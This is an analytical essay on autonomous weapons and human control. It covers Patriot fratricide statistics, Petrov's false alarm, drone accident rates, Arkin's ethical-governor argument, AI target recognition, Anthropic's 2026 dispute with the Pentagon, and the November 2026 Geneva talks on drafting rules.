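The software's error rate looks very low until it is set against the number of real targets. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the Pentagon, compares about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft with nine engagements of enemy missiles in 30 days. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on about one flight in 20,500, yet:

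share of engagements that were mistaken = 2 ÷ (2 + 9) = 18%

If Patriot had engaged 900 Iraqi missiles and made the same two mistakes, mistaken attacks would have been 0.2% of its engagements. The Board noted that largely automatic operation and trust in the software suited heavy missile attacks, but almost everything in the sky in Iraq was friendly.

Telling crews to be more suspicious would not have been enough. Nine of the 11 engagements were against real missiles, so a crew that knew only the software's conclusion would usually have been right to fire. To recognise the exceptions, crews needed evidence from another source. The Board found that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, and that batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. Better links would help an automatic battery as much as a crewed one.

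The Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley also wanted longer and harder training, but he accepted that many ballistic missiles at once could overwhelm a crew, which would then need near-autonomous operation. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did damage.

The Air Force reacted to the second loss by forbidding Patriot batteries to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to ask for approval. The restriction did no harm only because, by luck, no more missiles came.

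### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* recounts that the computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest" and that Petrov's instructions were to rely on it. He told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned.

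A satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as a launch. A program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed, according to RFE/RL.

Unlike the Patriot crews, Petrov had a separate source of information and some time to use it. Radar operators told him they could see no missiles. This was weak evidence, because radar could detect missiles only well after launch, but Petrov considered radar more reliable than the satellites. He also found it suspicious that the warning had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks. Even so, he later put the odds that he was right at 50-50.

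It is uncertain whether Petrov prevented a war. The retired general Vladimir Dvorkin says in the Los Angeles Times article *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating. Dvorkin may have wanted to defend the system he had served, but if he was right, Petrov was one of several safeguards, all of which would be missing from a machine that launched missiles on satellite warnings alone.

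Engineers could have built in the same safeguard by requiring radar to confirm any warning, but waiting for radar leaves a country fewer minutes to respond to a real attack. A program would also have applied the rule every time, whereas Petrov thought that his colleagues, career soldiers trained to obey, would have passed the warning on. If he was right, the outcome depended on which operator was on duty.

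### Aircraft with remote pilots

Armed forces have flown large drones for decades, but a remote pilot who can act in time is still an operator. The drones' accident record is therefore evidence about moving pilots to the ground, not about removing them. American forces count an accident as serious, or "Class A", if it kills someone, destroys the aircraft or costs more than a set amount.

In 2003 a Pentagon reliability study put the Predator drone's rate at 32 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, while the F-16 fighter's rate was about 3.5. A decade later the Predator's rate had fallen to about 5 and the newer Reaper's was about 3, both higher than the F-16's rate of about 2.

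Pentagon planners attributed about 17% of drone accidents at the time of that study mainly to human error, compared with about 85% for crewed aircraft. This looks like a benefit of taking the pilot out of the cockpit, but it is the same illusion as in the airline statistics. If those shares applied to the Predator and the F-16, the calculation would be:

- Predator: 32 × 0.17 = about 5 human-error accidents per 100,000 hours.
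- F-16: 3.5 × 0.85 = about 3.

The drones' engines and flight controls failed often because designers had given them fewer backups, partly since there was no crew aboard to protect. The 17% also covers only main causes. When a 2005 American military analysis of 221 drone accidents included contributing causes, it found human factors in about 60% of the accidents.

Remote pilots also have difficulties that pilots in a cockpit do not. They see through a camera, cannot feel the aircraft move, and may lose the radio link. Some of these problems are reasons for more automation. The Army's Gray Eagle, for example, takes off and lands by itself, so its crew does not have to judge a landing through a narrow camera view.

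### Arkin's argument

The roboticist Ronald Arkin wants to automate the decision to attack as well as the flying, if machines can make it better. He argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related papers that they eventually could:

- Soldiers break the laws of war partly because they are frightened, angry or vengeful.
- A robot has none of these feelings, and need not shoot first to protect itself.
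- It can combine information from many sensors quickly, without ignoring whatever contradicts its expectations.
- So a well-designed robot could kill fewer people unlawfully than soldiers do.

Arkin judges armed robots against real soldiers rather than against perfection. He cites scenario fulfilment on the Vincennes and an American military survey in Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians. His design includes an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them. He has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they meet the standard.

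The Vincennes case does support him on expectations, since Aegis kept recording a climb while frightened people reported a descent. The Patriot case supports his critics, because a system without fear or anger still destroyed two friendly aircraft. Freedom from emotion does not help a machine that has misidentified its target. Having a robot wait before firing is also useful only when the robot alone is at risk. A robot searching a house can let someone shoot at it first, but a Patriot battery that waits puts the people behind it at risk.

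Much of the harm to civilians in war is also deliberate rather than an error. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) cites a UN report that drones caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. According to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), people still control such drones, though from very far away. Keeping an operator does not guarantee restraint. But a machine that feels no anger will not protect civilians from a commander who wants to attack them, because it also lacks the conscience that makes some soldiers refuse.

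### Recognising whom to attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, doubts that machines can recognise who is a lawful target. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* explains the committee's argument that a fighter who drops a weapon and surrenders gains legal protection within seconds, and that noticing this may depend on understanding a gesture in context. A wounded fighter or a farmer with a rifle presents a similar problem. Most recognition tests measure whether a system can tell if an image contains a person or a gun, which is an easier task.

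Public comparisons with human analysts are scarce, even for the easier question. In early 2024 Bloomberg reported American Army figures for Maven, the Pentagon's target-finding software. Soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Vision models have improved greatly since then, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. But a good score on ordinary images would not show how well the software performs against an enemy, who can paint, cover or imitate a tank in ways chosen to defeat the current version.

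The public information from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about how widely armed forces use AI, with much less about how often it is right. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. If, for example, it detected 200,000 and 1% were wrong, 2,000 people or places would have been wrongly marked for attack. Analysts might catch those errors if they had time to examine each target, but the software is attractive because it is fast, and that speed leaves them less time to check.

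Many drones in Ukraine now steer themselves over the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones. This helps when jamming cuts the radio link. A person has usually chosen the target, so the Red Cross would not call such a drone autonomous merely because it steers itself. But if the link is lost, the operator cannot call off the attack. At 100 km/h, the drone takes 18 seconds to cover the distance, long enough for a soldier to surrender or a child to walk into view.

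RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that Ukrainian operators increasingly assign a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one, and that manufacturers expect people to still make the decision to strike. When one person handles several drones, that decision could become the kind of monitoring that people do badly.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. It said current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough". It called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine "vital to the defense of democracy" and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes a later company statement that using the models this way would endanger American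 troops and civilians.

In ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, a Pentagon spokesman says the department does not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but insists on using Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Both sides said they wanted people involved, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could make that a condition. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that a senior official accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally.

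Anthropic's warning is more credible because the company knows its models well and risked losing a valuable customer by refusing. But it gave no error rate in these statements, which described the general-purpose models of February 2026. The warning is weak evidence about a narrow system that only has to recognise incoming missiles, and it will need to be reassessed as models improve.

Other objections would apply even to reliable weapons. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, told KPBS that letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions crosses a moral line, however good the technology becomes. She also said that nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law, so the commander has to remain responsible. Someone who accepts the moral objection could agree with Arkin that robots would make fewer errors and still want to ban them. The accountability objection is easier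 to meet, at least in principle, because a law could make the commander or the manufacturer responsible for what the weapon does.

### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. A group of experts has two years to write a text and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The text could be voluntary, but the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was "still open".

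About 100 countries wanted binding rules, Al Bayan reports, but the convention's 128 members decide by consensus. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a new treaty and argued that existing law was enough. The United States proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the text uses another verb, which Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives as "develop" and the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) gives as "elaborate".

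The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any whose effects nobody can predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target and on where and how long they may operate, along with an effective way to switch them off. These limits resemble a robotaxi's operating domain. A weapon that may attack only incoming missiles, near one ship and for one hour, is far less likely to encounter a surrendering soldier than one that searches a town for a week. However, limits on place and time would not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because Patriot was defending its assigned area.

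Many governments and campaigners also want to require "meaningful human control", according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). RBC-Ukraine reports that in September American and Russian delegates removed a draft requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before an attack. If the experts restore it, they will still have to specify what the person must know and how long the check must take. American air-defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a rule requiring "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. He writes that officials considered little more than "a warm body" at the controls enough to satisfy the rule.
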